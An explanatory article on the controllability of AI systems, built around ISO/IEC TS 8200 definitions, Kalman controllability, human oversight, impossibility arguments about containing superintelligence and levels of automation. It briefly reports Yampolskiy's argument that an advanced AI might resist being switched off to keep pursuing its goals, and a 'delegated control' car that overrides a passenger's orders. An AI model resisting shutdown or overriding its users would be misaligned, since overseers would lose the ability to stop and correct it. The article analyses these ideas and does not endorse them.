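# Controllability of AI systems: external control, intervention and unsupervised automated decisions

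## What does it mean for an AI system to be controllable?

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a person, or another agent outside the system, intervene in how it works. It matters for safety because nobody can fully predict the behaviour of many AI systems, especially those that learn from data, so a person or another agent must be able to notice problems and intervene in time. The controls are often simple, such as a stop button, a manual mode, a command that undoes a setting, or a sensor that cuts the power to another machine. Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issue joint standards for information technology.

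A robot lawnmower, for example, leaves its charging station on a schedule, uses a camera and a trained image classifier to steer around obstacles, cuts the grass and drives back. Suppose the classifier mistakes a bed of low flowers for lawn. To correct the mower, its owner has to find out that it is mowing the flower bed, either by looking out of the window or from the map in the phone app, and she needs a working way to intervene. If the stop button is broken, she can't stop the mower even though she can see on the map where it is. A working button doesn't help either if she is in another room and the app reads "mowing, all normal", because she has no reason to press it.

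### The definition and its two conditions

The definition stands in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the general AI vocabulary with the number ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a more specialised document with the number TS 8200, takes it over: controllability is the property "which allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". According to TS 8200, a system can achieve it under two conditions, which match the two needs of the mower's owner:

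- The system can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause a change of state.

Both conditions are stricter than they first appear. A light that blinks fourteen times represents a state of the mower, but an owner without the manual can't interpret it, and a printout of the classifier's parameters would help her even less. The second condition is met only once the blades are still, even if the app has already confirmed "stop command sent".

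In the engineering sense used in ISO/IEC TS 8200, controlling something means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action where the two differ. Monitoring depends on the first condition and correction on the second, but comparison requires a controller who knows what the system should be doing, which neither condition guarantees. Even if the mower reports its position to the centimetre, a house-sitter who mistakes the flowers for weeds won't stop it from cutting them.

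### The vocabulary, applied to the mower

A *controller* is an authorised human or another external agent that performs control. The mower's owner and the neighbour she gives the PIN to before a holiday are both controllers. A thief who guesses the PIN can steer the mower just as well, but is not a controller in this sense because he is not authorised.

The controller acts on *control points*, the parts of a system's interface where someone or something can apply control. A control point can be a function, a physical facility such as a switch, or a subsystem that receives signals. The mower has a red button on its back, a set of commands in the app and a receiver for the signal from the boundary wire. The subset of control points that is useful for a given purpose is the *span of control*. The span for stopping the blades consists of the red button and the app's stop command. The span for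 keeping the mower out of the flower bed next week consists of the boundary wire and the map editor. Some control points exist specifically for control, while others are normal functions that a controller can use for it, as when the owner gets the mower off the flowers by ordering it home to charge.

ISO/IEC consider control effective only if the controller uses the right span, the system is open to control at that moment with acceptable side effects, and the control then works as intended. An owner who deletes tomorrow's run from the calendar uses a valid control point, but the deletion does nothing for the flowers today.

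A *system state* is a stage of the system's operation, described by internal parameters and observable characteristics. Many quantities in the mower vary continuously, such as battery voltage, wheel speed and the classifier's confidence. The designers group them into a few states: charging, driving out, mowing, returning and stopped. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough for tests, be observable to qualified people and have a defined way to enter it.

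A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and uncertain states count as unsafe too. Under this cautious convention, a mower whose status is unknown is in an unsafe state even if it is standing still and harmless.

Safety in this sense differs from working properly. A mower that fails to leave its station is not working but is safe, while one that keeps to its schedule as a toddler crawls across the lawn is working but unsafe. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI system for credit applications that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts a repayment risk. The system has failed to operate as specified, but this does not mean that it has entered an unsafe state. The applicant still suffers an unwanted consequence, however, so whether the state is safe depends on whose wishes count, and the people who use the definition have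 to decide that.

The *out-of-control state* is the unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible control instructions. The mower enters this state when it drives behind a metal shed that blocks the radio signal and wet grass has jammed the red button. It may still cut the grass well. ISO/IEC lists communication interruption, "system defection", resource limitation and security as causes, without claiming that the list is complete. From the context, "defection" seems to mean a defect. The definition does not clearly cover a system that could execute a stop instruction but doesn't. Such a system fails the second condition of controllability, but it is not obvious that it "cannot" carry out the instruction.

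The flower bed example also shows a difficulty with the first condition. A controller can observe a system by querying its parameters, by receiving status signals from it, or by watching its physical behaviour. The first two methods depend on information from the system itself. The mower's classifier has labelled the flowers as lawn, so the app accurately displays a wrong result, and the owner has to look out of the window for independent evidence. Designers also cannot count on having identified every state in advance, and a status display has no label for a state they missed. For deep learning, in which layered networks acquire their behaviour from examples, ISO/IEC concede that nobody can determine the whole range of outputs beforehand and that unidentified states can always exist.

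### Two systems in one, and an open place for the controller

Under the definition that TS 8200 inherits, an external agent controls the AI system. ISO/IEC therefore regard a controllable AI system as a system of systems, in which one part implements the AI and another implements the control. In the mower, the first part consists of the camera, the classifier and the route planner. The second includes the red button, the relay behind it and a tilt sensor that stops the blades when someone lifts the machine. This second part counts as the external agent, so "external" means outside the AI rather than outside the product, and the tilt sensor qualifies even though it sits under the same cover as the classifier.

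The practical reason for separating the two parts is to keep them from failing together. If the stop signal had to pass through the software that plans the route, the fault that sent the mower into the flowers might also block that signal. Engineers of functional safety, the discipline concerned with systems that keep machinery from doing harm, have long made similar separations. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, treats the control system of a piece of equipment as separate and distinct from the equipment. It also describes a "supervisor", a technical function or a human being that validates or approves an AI system's automated decisions. According to the report, a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for instance where decisions are highly complex or a learning system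 has acquired new behaviour.

ISO/IEC describe the features that make control possible and expressly do not presuppose who or what the controller is. The external agent may even use reinforcement learning, a method by which software improves its choices through rewards, to work out its control logic, so that one learning system controls another. Leaving this open is useful because an automatic controller such as a tilt sensor acts faster than any owner could and also works at night. The drawback is that a product can satisfy the definition even if no human can intervene. If the controller is itself hard to predict, somebody has to ask the same questions about it that the owner asked about the mower.

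ISO/IEC 22989 calls a system *heteronomous* if it operates under outside intervention, control or oversight. The amount of outside control varies with the level of automation.

### Other meanings of the word

Several neighbouring fields use "controllability" or "control" for something else, and a claim that is true in one sense may be false in another.

The oldest of these meanings is mathematical. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960 for systems whose state x, a list of n numbers, changes according to

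x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x′ is the rate of change of x, and u is the input. The constant matrix A describes how the state develops by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. Such a system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some input drives it from the first to the second in finite time. By Kalman's condition, this holds exactly when the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n, which means that its columns span every direction in which the state can vary. The columns of B are the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately, and the later columns are directions that the input reaches through the system's own dynamics.

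Suppose the mower runs along a straight line with position p and speed v, and the motor sets its acceleration u. Then p′ = v and v′ = u. The matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), B is the column (0, 1), and AB is the column (1, 0). B and AB are independent, so the rank is 2 and the mower is controllable. The motor controls the position by changing the speed.

Now take two identical mowers that receive the same radio command u, with speeds v₁ and v₂ and some friction:

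v₁′ = −v₁ + u  
v₂′ = −v₂ + u

B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (−1, −1), which is a multiple of B. The rank is therefore 1, and the pair fails the condition, which requires 2. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows why. The difference d = v₁ − v₂ obeys d′ = −d, which does not contain u, so once both mowers run at the same speed, no command can make one go faster than the other.

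Neither result settles whether the mowers are controllable in the sense of TS 8200. The pair that fails Kalman's condition can easily be brought to rest, because friction slows both machines when u = 0, and a householder wants little more than that. TS 8200 requires transitions to a limited set of acceptable target states, whereas Kalman's definition requires every state to be reachable. The single mower passes Kalman's condition even if its own software chooses u and no outsider can access it, because the equations don't specify who supplies the input. They also don't limit the size of u, so a mower with a weak motor passes as easily as one with a strong motor. Nor does the condition cover whether anyone can tell what state the system is in. Control theorists treat that as a separate property, observability, with its own rank condition, while TS 8200 makes a looser version of it the first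 half of controllability.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver" (cited in Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). Engineers use it, along with severity and exposure, to rate hazardous events. The same car can therefore be controllable when a fault occurs on dry asphalt but not when it occurs on a wet bend. This definition no longer works when there is no driver. Shinde and colleagues propose to keep the idea of avoiding harm but to replace the driver's reactions with the vehicle's own fallback capability, and the driver's understanding of what the car will do with the ability of people outside to anticipate it. This broader definition includes cases in which the vehicle avoids harm without outside intervention.

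*User controllability* is part of usability in ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems. According to ISO/IEC, the quality model emphasises the interface through which a controller exercises control, while TS 8200 emphasises the functions that make control possible. For the mower, the interface includes a large, well-labelled stop symbol in the app, and the functions include the relay that cuts the current. In a discussion of automated processes, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) cites one definition of a related notion from human-computer interaction, the ability "to maintain direction over the whole course of the interaction". This definition suits a dialogue with a program better than a lawnmower that is meant to work without direction. The paper prefers *intervenability*, a variant of controllability that aims to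 let users step in without having to monitor the AI in detail or routinely correct it.

Finally, risk managers use "controls" to mean measures that an organisation takes. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, uses "control" for an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk, and ISO/IEC distinguish this meaning from their own. A school that allows mowing only outside lesson hours has introduced a control. This rule may well protect the children better than the red button does, but it doesn't change how controllable the mower is.

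### Oversight and alignment

Human oversight means that people supervise a system and have the authority to intervene. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight. A supervisor needs a working stop function, but a system can have one without anyone supervising it. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a French-language analysis that relates standards to the European Union's AI Act, divides oversight into three components: understanding the system, monitoring it and intervening in it. Controllability provides the information needed for monitoring and the means of intervention, but people must supply the understanding, attention and authority to act.

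Not everyone distinguishes the two terms. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "human controllability" to cover the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene and override, as well as operators' situation awareness, audit trails and regulatory supervision. This broader sense is a useful reminder to engineers that a stop switch protects nobody unless someone is there to use it. The narrower sense is more useful for analysis because the remedies differ. The manufacturer must repair the mower if the stop command does not reach it, but better hardware will not help if the command gets through and the owner never watches the mower.

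Intervention can also make matters worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not notice black ice, cannot see why the automated car is going so carefully and takes over. Both TS 8200 conditions may hold even though the driver is wrong to take control. Controllability lets an outsider influence the outcome, but whether this reduces the risk depends on what the outsider knows.

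Controllability also differs from alignment. A system is aligned if it has the goals that its developers or users intend it to have. Alignment therefore concerns what the system does when nobody interferes, while controllability concerns what happens when somebody does. A system can have either property without the other. A mower with a severed stop cable may cut the lawn well for years even though nobody can stop it with the button, while another mower may run over the flowers every day but stop as soon as someone touches the button. *Position* (2026) argues that AI safety requires effective controllability. It notes that a present-day AI system may be helpful, harmless and robust in many benchmark tests and still fail to remain under meaningful authority once something goes wrong in use. The paper calls for control that operators can enforce while the system runs, which matters most for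 AI agents because they pursue a task over many steps.

A truly aligned system would need no stop button if anyone could establish its alignment beforehand. But ISO/IEC consider controllability important precisely for systems whose techniques do not allow full explanation or verifiable behaviour, and the evidence that those systems behave well is their past behaviour. If the cable to a robotic mower's stop button is severed, an owner whose mower has always worked flawlessly may not discover the fault until she first needs to stop it. Controllability is not enough on its own either, because someone has to catch each error of a badly behaved system in time, and a mower can do a lot of damage while nobody is watching.

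### The standing of TS 8200

TS 8200 is a voluntary 34-page technical specification by the ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC intend it primarily as guidance for design and use, although it includes requirements on controllability and methods for testing it. They address it to companies, public agencies and non-profit organisations. The project began in August 2021, and ISO/IEC published the specification on 10 April 2024, with some of the language softened. In the original statement of purpose, available in the project record for ISO/IEC TS 8200, a transfer of control "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. In the published introduction, the transfer "ideally" stays within such limits.

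In July 2026, ISO's catalogue listed the first edition of ISO/IEC TS 8200 as published, with no later edition, and in August the British Standards Institution listed it as current. TS 8200 relies on the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which the British catalogue listed in July as current but under review. A new definition of controllability in that standard would not automatically apply to TS 8200, because TS 8200 cites the 2022 edition by date and, under ISO/IEC's rules, a dated reference covers only the cited edition.

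## Why does limited predictability put people at risk?

People protect themselves from machines largely by predicting what the machines will do. A factory owner who knows how far a robot arm can reach puts a fence at that distance. Where nobody can work out a system's behaviour beforehand, such precautions have gaps, and ISO/IEC build their case for controllability on this problem. The introduction to TS 8200 contains an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

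1. Some characteristics of AI systems make their behaviour hard to predict.
2. Behaviour that nobody predicted can harm users and other people.
3. Therefore a person or another external agent must be able to intervene.

The conclusion follows only if the intervention comes in time and does no more damage than it prevents, a further premise that ISO/IEC leave unstated. The argument also depends on somebody using the system, since leaving it switched off would protect people just as well.

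In the project proposal, ISO/IEC named the lack of full explanation and deep neural networks as examples of what makes behaviour uncertain, and end users as the people at risk. The published text mentions only "some characteristics" but adds "other persons" to the users. In the proposal, ISO/IEC also warned of bad consequences if an AI system may take wrong decisions without outside intervention. They dropped "wrong" from the published text, which now covers unwanted consequences if the system may take any decisions without outside intervention. The broader wording is better because a decision can be correct by the system's specification and still hurt someone.

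### Where the unpredictability comes from

At least six things make AI behaviour hard to predict. A lender that uses AI to decide credit applications could face all of them.

*Unfamiliar inputs.* The lender trained its model on applicants with a monthly salary. When a musician applies whose income arrives in a few large sums a year, the model still produces a score, because an ordinary classifier computes an output from whatever numbers it receives. The developers tested the model on people like those in the training data, so the test results are weak evidence of how well it scores the musician.

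If a lender's AI system writes letters to loan applicants, the lender can't check every possible letter in advance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different strings of 200 words, most of them nonsense. A system that only approves or refuses loans has just two outputs, but its developers may still not know which applicants it will refuse.

If the lender updates the model every night with new repayment records, the model in operation in June is no longer the one that passed its tests in March. ISO and IEC set separate controllability requirements for systems that keep learning in use.

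Language models generate text piece by piece and usually draw each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose one in 1,000 answers to a question is unacceptable. A tester who asks it 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing a bad answer. If 10,000 customers then ask it, about ten will get a bad answer.

An AI agent that gets each step right with a probability of 99% has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error (0.99¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. Often they aren't, because an agent may repair a mistake or base later steps on it, so the real figure can be higher or lower. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a property that holds for a single output of a language model does not necessarily hold for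 an agent that runs the model in a loop.

The environment can react to what an AI system does. ISO/IEC describe an AI-based vehicle accelerating from low to high speed. Air resistance and stability change with speed, and subsystems such as the electronic stability program have to readjust, so the vehicle goes through an unstable period before it settles. People react too. Once applicants find out that the lender's system favours a certain job title, more of them will claim it, and the title will then predict repayment less well than it did in the training data.

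Unpredictability puts people at risk when some of a system's possible behaviours are harmful and people cannot prepare for them. A music player in shuffle mode, for example, is unpredictable but harmless.

### Safety and success

A system can be safe, work as specified, both, or neither. ISO/IEC's example of the wrongly blocked loan is one of these four combinations, and examples from the same lender can illustrate the other three.

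| | Operates as specified | Fails to operate as specified |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The system approves a loan that the applicant can repay. | The system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts a repayment risk (ISO/IEC's example). |
| **Unsafe** | The system follows its rules correctly, but the rules ignore debts to other lenders, and it grants loans that ruin the borrowers. | A fault makes the system pay out the same loan repeatedly, and it no longer accepts the stop command. |

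Ordinary fault monitoring checks whether a system meets its specification. It can catch the blocked loan and the repeated payment, but it will miss the ruinous loans because they comply with the rules. To notice them, the lender has to look at consequences the specification doesn't cover, such as how borrowers are coping a year later.

The table also shows that an emergency stop moves the system from an unsafe state to a safe one in which it no longer does its job. Losing the service is worthwhile for the lender while duplicate payments are going out, but not if the alarm was false.

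False alarms matter because the rule is to count uncertain states as unsafe. If the lender's activity log breaks off, staff must treat the system as unsafe until they know more, even though it is probably working normally. Anyone who wants to keep the system running has to show that it is safe. Deep-learning systems can always have unidentified states, and if the rule covers those too, nobody can ever show that such a system is free of unsafe states.

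The rule applies to individual states, so a deep-learning system that has some unknown states may still be in a known safe one at any given moment. But the rule does affect how a monitor should work. A monitor that looks for known dangers will miss a state that nobody has thought of, while one that checks whether the system is still in a known safe state will raise the alarm. The second kind also causes more interruptions. If 2% of 10,000 daily applications look unfamiliar, the lender's staff have 200 cases a day to examine by hand.

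ISO/IEC do not define "uncertain", and an unidentified state may not look uncertain to anyone. The model may give the musician a high confidence score, and the display may report normal operation. The rule protects people only if a person or system detects the uncertainty.

Limited predictability also makes testing harder. ISO/IEC want designers to test the transitions to the acceptable target states. A controller does not need to know exactly what went wrong to reach such a state, but testers cannot start a test from a state they have not identified, so they cannot be sure the stop command works from there. This is a further reason to route the stop through hardware that does not depend on the AI software.

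### The case that control is impossible

ISO/IEC treat unpredictability as a reason to control AI systems, whereas the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that it is one of several reasons why people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concedes that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

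*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any human. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy, the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence.

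The proof also requires the person to predict all the decisions. A chess player who sees that a computer can give mate in one move can predict that move without playing as well as the computer. Yampolskiy rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, not statistical prediction. He notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know its moves in advance but did know that it would try to win. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simulated physical processes whose large-scale behaviour is predictable even though nobody can compute their details by a shortcut. A controller often needs only this coarser knowledge.

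The argument about control itself came a year later. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
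- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with the order "Disobey!". A system fails to follow this order whether it obeys or disobeys, so no system can obey every order. Delegated control fails, he argues, because a superintelligent adviser would have values superior to ours and therefore different from them, so it would have to impose its values on us or replace us with people who share them. The two types of control in between trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. He concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

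The paradox is sound but proves little about stop buttons. It shows that no agent can carry out every conceivable order, and the survey acknowledges that this applies to any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control, including humans. An employer can still send home an employee who cannot obey the order "disobey me". The out-of-control state in TS 8200 also concerns only *feasible* instructions. The survey also calls for more research on the other three types of control. As for delegated control, an adviser can share a person's values and still be useful. A doctor shares the patient's goal of recovery and is useful because she knows more about medicine.

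### The halting problem

A more rigorous argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer program can solve. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) derive it from the halting problem, which is to find one general procedure that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

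Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure H existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. Many individual programs are still easy to judge.

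Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm. They assume a checker, Harm(R, D), which always determines correctly whether program R with input D will harm humans. They then construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, and afterwards executes a routine that harms people. The harmful routine starts only if T finishes. Therefore

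Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T stops on I.

A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Anyone who wanted to contain it would then face the general form of the harm question, which is unsolvable.

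Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Without the second condition, the task would be trivial, because a strategy could block everything. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that is always right, but it permits a cautious one that also blocks some harmless actions. The rule that uncertain states count as unsafe is cautious in this way, and it makes the machine less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that complete isolation would forgo the benefits people built the machine to provide. They also accept approximate solutions, with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

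### What the proofs leave open

The most direct reply is that engineers do not have to deal with all possible programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes how it is applied. Nobody has a procedure that proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has been proved. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends is entirely predictable, and researchers have formally verified the implementation of an operating system.

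That alone does not settle the matter, because a single fixed program may be able to run any program it receives as input, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume one that can. CSER therefore adds that developers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that even a system better than humans at all the tasks they routinely face would not need to execute them. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions are practical. Formal verification works for tightly limited programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they expect a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change to need more freedom. The two sides disagree about how general a useful system must be, which the theorem does not determine.

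Melo and colleagues show what a restricted design could look like. A feed-forward neural network, in which data pass through a fixed series of layers, always finishes its computation. A tester could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs of L bits, but this is impractical because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels allows more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing it with an approved default if it fails. They regard writing a check that captures what people want as the main practical difficulty, although the result always satisfies whatever check is used.

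People can sometimes decide a hard individual case even when no general method exists. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size, written for a very simple computer, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No method identifies it for every size. In 2021 the best candidate with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that it held the record because nobody had managed to analyse about 40 other programs. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, supplied the proof in 2024. Deciding this one case took decades, even though the program is far smaller than any AI system.

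Yampolskiy had already answered the point about restricted designs. He agrees that researchers can in theory design a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but he thinks it unlikely that they will. He estimates that about 100 of the 10,000 people at a large machine-learning conference attend its safety workshop. Even if each of them were ten times as productive as the others, the chance that a safety-minded developer would build the first general AI would be about 9%, which leaves 91% for an "arbitrary" AI. Workshop attendance is a crude measure of who builds safe systems. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. A careless developer's program is still one particular program that others can examine and restrict, although the carelessness may make this much harder.

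Another reply is that feedback can reduce the need for prediction. In what ISO/IEC call a closed-loop system, the output influences the next control action. An air conditioner compares the current temperature with the target and cools the room if it is too warm, so its designer didn't have to predict whether the heat would come from the sun, an open oven or twenty guests.

Yampolskiy uses the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby to argue that a regulator which reacts to errors can never be perfect. It gets its information from those errors, so if it kept the error at zero, it would have no information and could not regulate. A related theorem by Conant and Ashby holds that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates, and Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. But this theorem concerns the best possible regulation,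 and a very rough model is enough for someone who only wants to shut a system down. Ashby's first point is harder to dismiss, because feedback works only if people can tolerate the errors it depends on.

Stopping a system requires even less knowledge of it than correcting it. Melo and colleagues note that developers already limit language models to a fixed number of steps, because nobody can be certain that a model will produce the marker that ends its text. The limit takes effect no matter what the model was about to write. For agents, Melo and colleagues propose a similar counter on the outer loop, so that the agent must reach a final state. This counter guarantees only that the agent will stop, and the agent may do damage before then. Stopping it earlier requires somebody to notice that something is wrong. Yampolskiy adds that an advanced system might resist being switched off because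 it could then no longer achieve its goals. This possibility matters most for agents that can access their own controls.

### Harm that is fast, hidden or irreversible

Feedback and stop commands work only after the system has begun to act, which is too late to prevent some kinds of harm. If the lender's system pays out 50 wrong loans a minute and a clerk needs ten minutes to notice and stop it, 500 wrong loans will have been paid out. An automatic limit reacts faster, but only to the quantities it measures. A human controller also needs time to take over, which adds to the delay.

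A controller can't correct harm it can't see. A lender discovers that it approved a bad loan when the borrower misses payments, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly treats musicians as bad risks and refuses them all, the repayment figures will still look excellent, and retraining the model on those figures every night won't remove the mistake. The lender could find it by approving a few refused applicants at random and tracking their payments, but it would have to accept some losses.

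When harm is irreversible, even one error may be too many. ISO/IEC note that not every change to a system's environment is recoverable and urge particular care in material processing and manufacturing. An operator can often reset a system that fails to reach its intended state and try again, but cannot restore a steel sheet that a machine has cut too short. Yampolskiy considers the extreme case and argues that partial safety does not exist when the existence of humanity is at stake. On this view, even a small but nonzero error rate, which is the best that Alfonseca and colleagues consider possible, would not be safe enough.

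In such cases, people have to set limits before the system acts, which still requires prediction, but of a less demanding kind. A lender that caps total payouts at €100,000 a day doesn't need to know which loans the system will approve, only that the cap will hold and that the lender can survive the loss. A mechanical stop on the cutting machine works the same way. Setting a limit is much harder for a system that may send any message to anyone, because nobody can predict how much damage a message could do.

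## How much outside control remains at each level of automation?

A cap on the lender's daily payouts and a clerk with a stop button are both forms of outside control. How much control remains depends partly on how automated the task is, and ISO/IEC 22989 defines three relevant terms. A system is *automated* if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is *heteronomous* if it operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight, and *autonomous* if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without any of these.

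Automation and heteronomy often go together. A washing machine runs its programme unattended, but its owner chooses the programme and can unplug the machine. By definition, automation excludes only *human* intervention, while the constraint in heteronomy can come from any external agent. A machine constrained by a monitoring program is therefore both automated and heteronomous.

Autonomy is harder to place because it is a capability, while heteronomy is a condition under which a system operates. Read literally, the definitions allow a system to be both. An AI system that could rewrite its own goals would be autonomous, but also heteronomous as long as an engineer watched over it and could overrule it. ISO/IEC nevertheless treat the two as separate categories. They use the word "autonomous" sparingly and define even an AI agent as an "automated" entity.

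### A drug pump at every level

ISO/IEC 22989 ranks systems by how much they do without outside help:

- No automation: an operator controls the system completely.
- Assistance: the system helps an operator.
- Partial automation: some sub-functions run by themselves, while an external agent remains in control of the system.
- Conditional automation: the system performs a specific task for a sustained period, and an external agent is ready to take over when necessary.
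- High automation: the system carries out parts of its mission without external intervention.
- Full automation: the system can carry out its whole mission without external intervention.

All six levels count as heteronomous, and autonomy is a separate category above them. The table of levels is in clause 5.13 of the published standard, and the corrected version that ISO/IEC issued in December 2025 keeps that number. The project proposal for TS 8200 refers to the clause as 5.12, its number in ISO/IEC's draft.

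For example, a pump might give an intensive-care patient noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The doctor wants a mean arterial pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury. Too little leaves the organs short of blood, and too much can cut off circulation in the fingers and toes. The effect fades within minutes, so even switching the pump off is dangerous.

With no automation, a nurse pushes the syringe by hand. With assistance, a display suggests a dose. A partially automated pump, like an ordinary hospital pump, uses a motor to maintain the flow rate the nurse has entered. A conditionally automated pump measures the patient's blood pressure, adjusts the dose and calls the nurse if it can't handle the situation. A highly automated pump can switch to a safe dose if a sensor fails, so no one needs to be on standby while the patient is stable, but staff still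 start and end the treatment. A fully automated pump also starts and ends the treatment itself. An autonomous pump could change its own blood pressure target from 65 to 75 mmHg, or remove the lock that restricts it to adults and start treating children.

| Level | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the dose? | Who can change or stop it? | Who must be ready to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse, at every moment |
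| Assistance | Doctor | Nurse, with a suggestion from the display | Nurse | Nurse, at every moment |
| Partial automation | Doctor | Nurse; the motor maintains it | Nurse | Nurse, who keeps watch |
| Conditional automation | Doctor | Pump | Nurse | Nurse, when the pump calls |
| High automation | Doctor | Pump, while the patient is stable | Depends on the design | Nobody while the patient is stable |
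| Full automation | Doctor | Pump, throughout | Depends on the design | Nobody |
| Autonomy | Pump can replace the doctor's goal | Pump | Depends on the design | Nobody |

The nurse stops choosing the dose at conditional automation, but she must remain on call until high automation. The pump can change the doctor's goal only at the level in the last row. From high automation upwards, the levels don't specify whether anyone can intervene to stop the pump. A manufacturer could sell two fully automated pumps with identical software, one with a manual mode and one without, and both would be at the same level.

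### Heteronomous systems with "no external control"

ISO/IEC TS 8200 states that heteronomous systems "range over a spectrum from no external control to direct control". This appears to contradict the definition of heteronomy, because a system without any external control would seem not to be heteronomous.

The contradiction disappears if "no external control" refers only to a system's individual actions, while heteronomy also covers control over its goals and domain of use. Nobody controls each dose from the fully automated pump, but the doctor has set the target and the hospital has decided which patients may receive the treatment. At the lowest level of automation, the nurse controls every millilitre given with the hand-operated syringe.

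This reading works for many ordinary devices. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) classifies a thermostat as automated but not autonomous, because an explicit controller makes its decisions for a fixed set of goals. The thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself, but the resident sets the temperature.

A space probe that has lost radio contact is harder to classify. It keeps taking the photographs it was programmed to take and can't give itself a new mission, so it isn't autonomous. But nobody can intervene in its operation, control it or oversee it any longer, so it is heteronomous only if its engineers' past choices count as a present constraint. ISO/IEC do not specify whether past choices count. If they don't, the probe is neither autonomous nor heteronomous. If they do, a heteronomous system can be in the out-of-control state, and a user can't tell from the word "heteronomous" whether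 she can stop the system.

The distinction between actions and goals also depends on how people describe the goal. Suppose the pump raises the target from 65 to 75 because its software contains a rule about kidney function. The pump has changed its goal if that goal was "keep the pressure at 65", but only the means if it was "protect the patient's organs". It is therefore autonomous under the first description and fully automated under the second, so a hospital that relies on the distinction has to write down which goals the pump may not change.

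The definition of heteronomy can also be read another way. It lists intervention, control and oversight as alternatives, so a system might be under oversight but not control, as when a nurse watches the pressure on a monitor without adjusting anything. This reading doesn't help with the space probe either. ISO/IEC make the definition harder to interpret by writing "external control or controllability" as if the two were interchangeable. A pump that nobody touches all night is not under direct control during those hours, but it is controllable if its stop button works.

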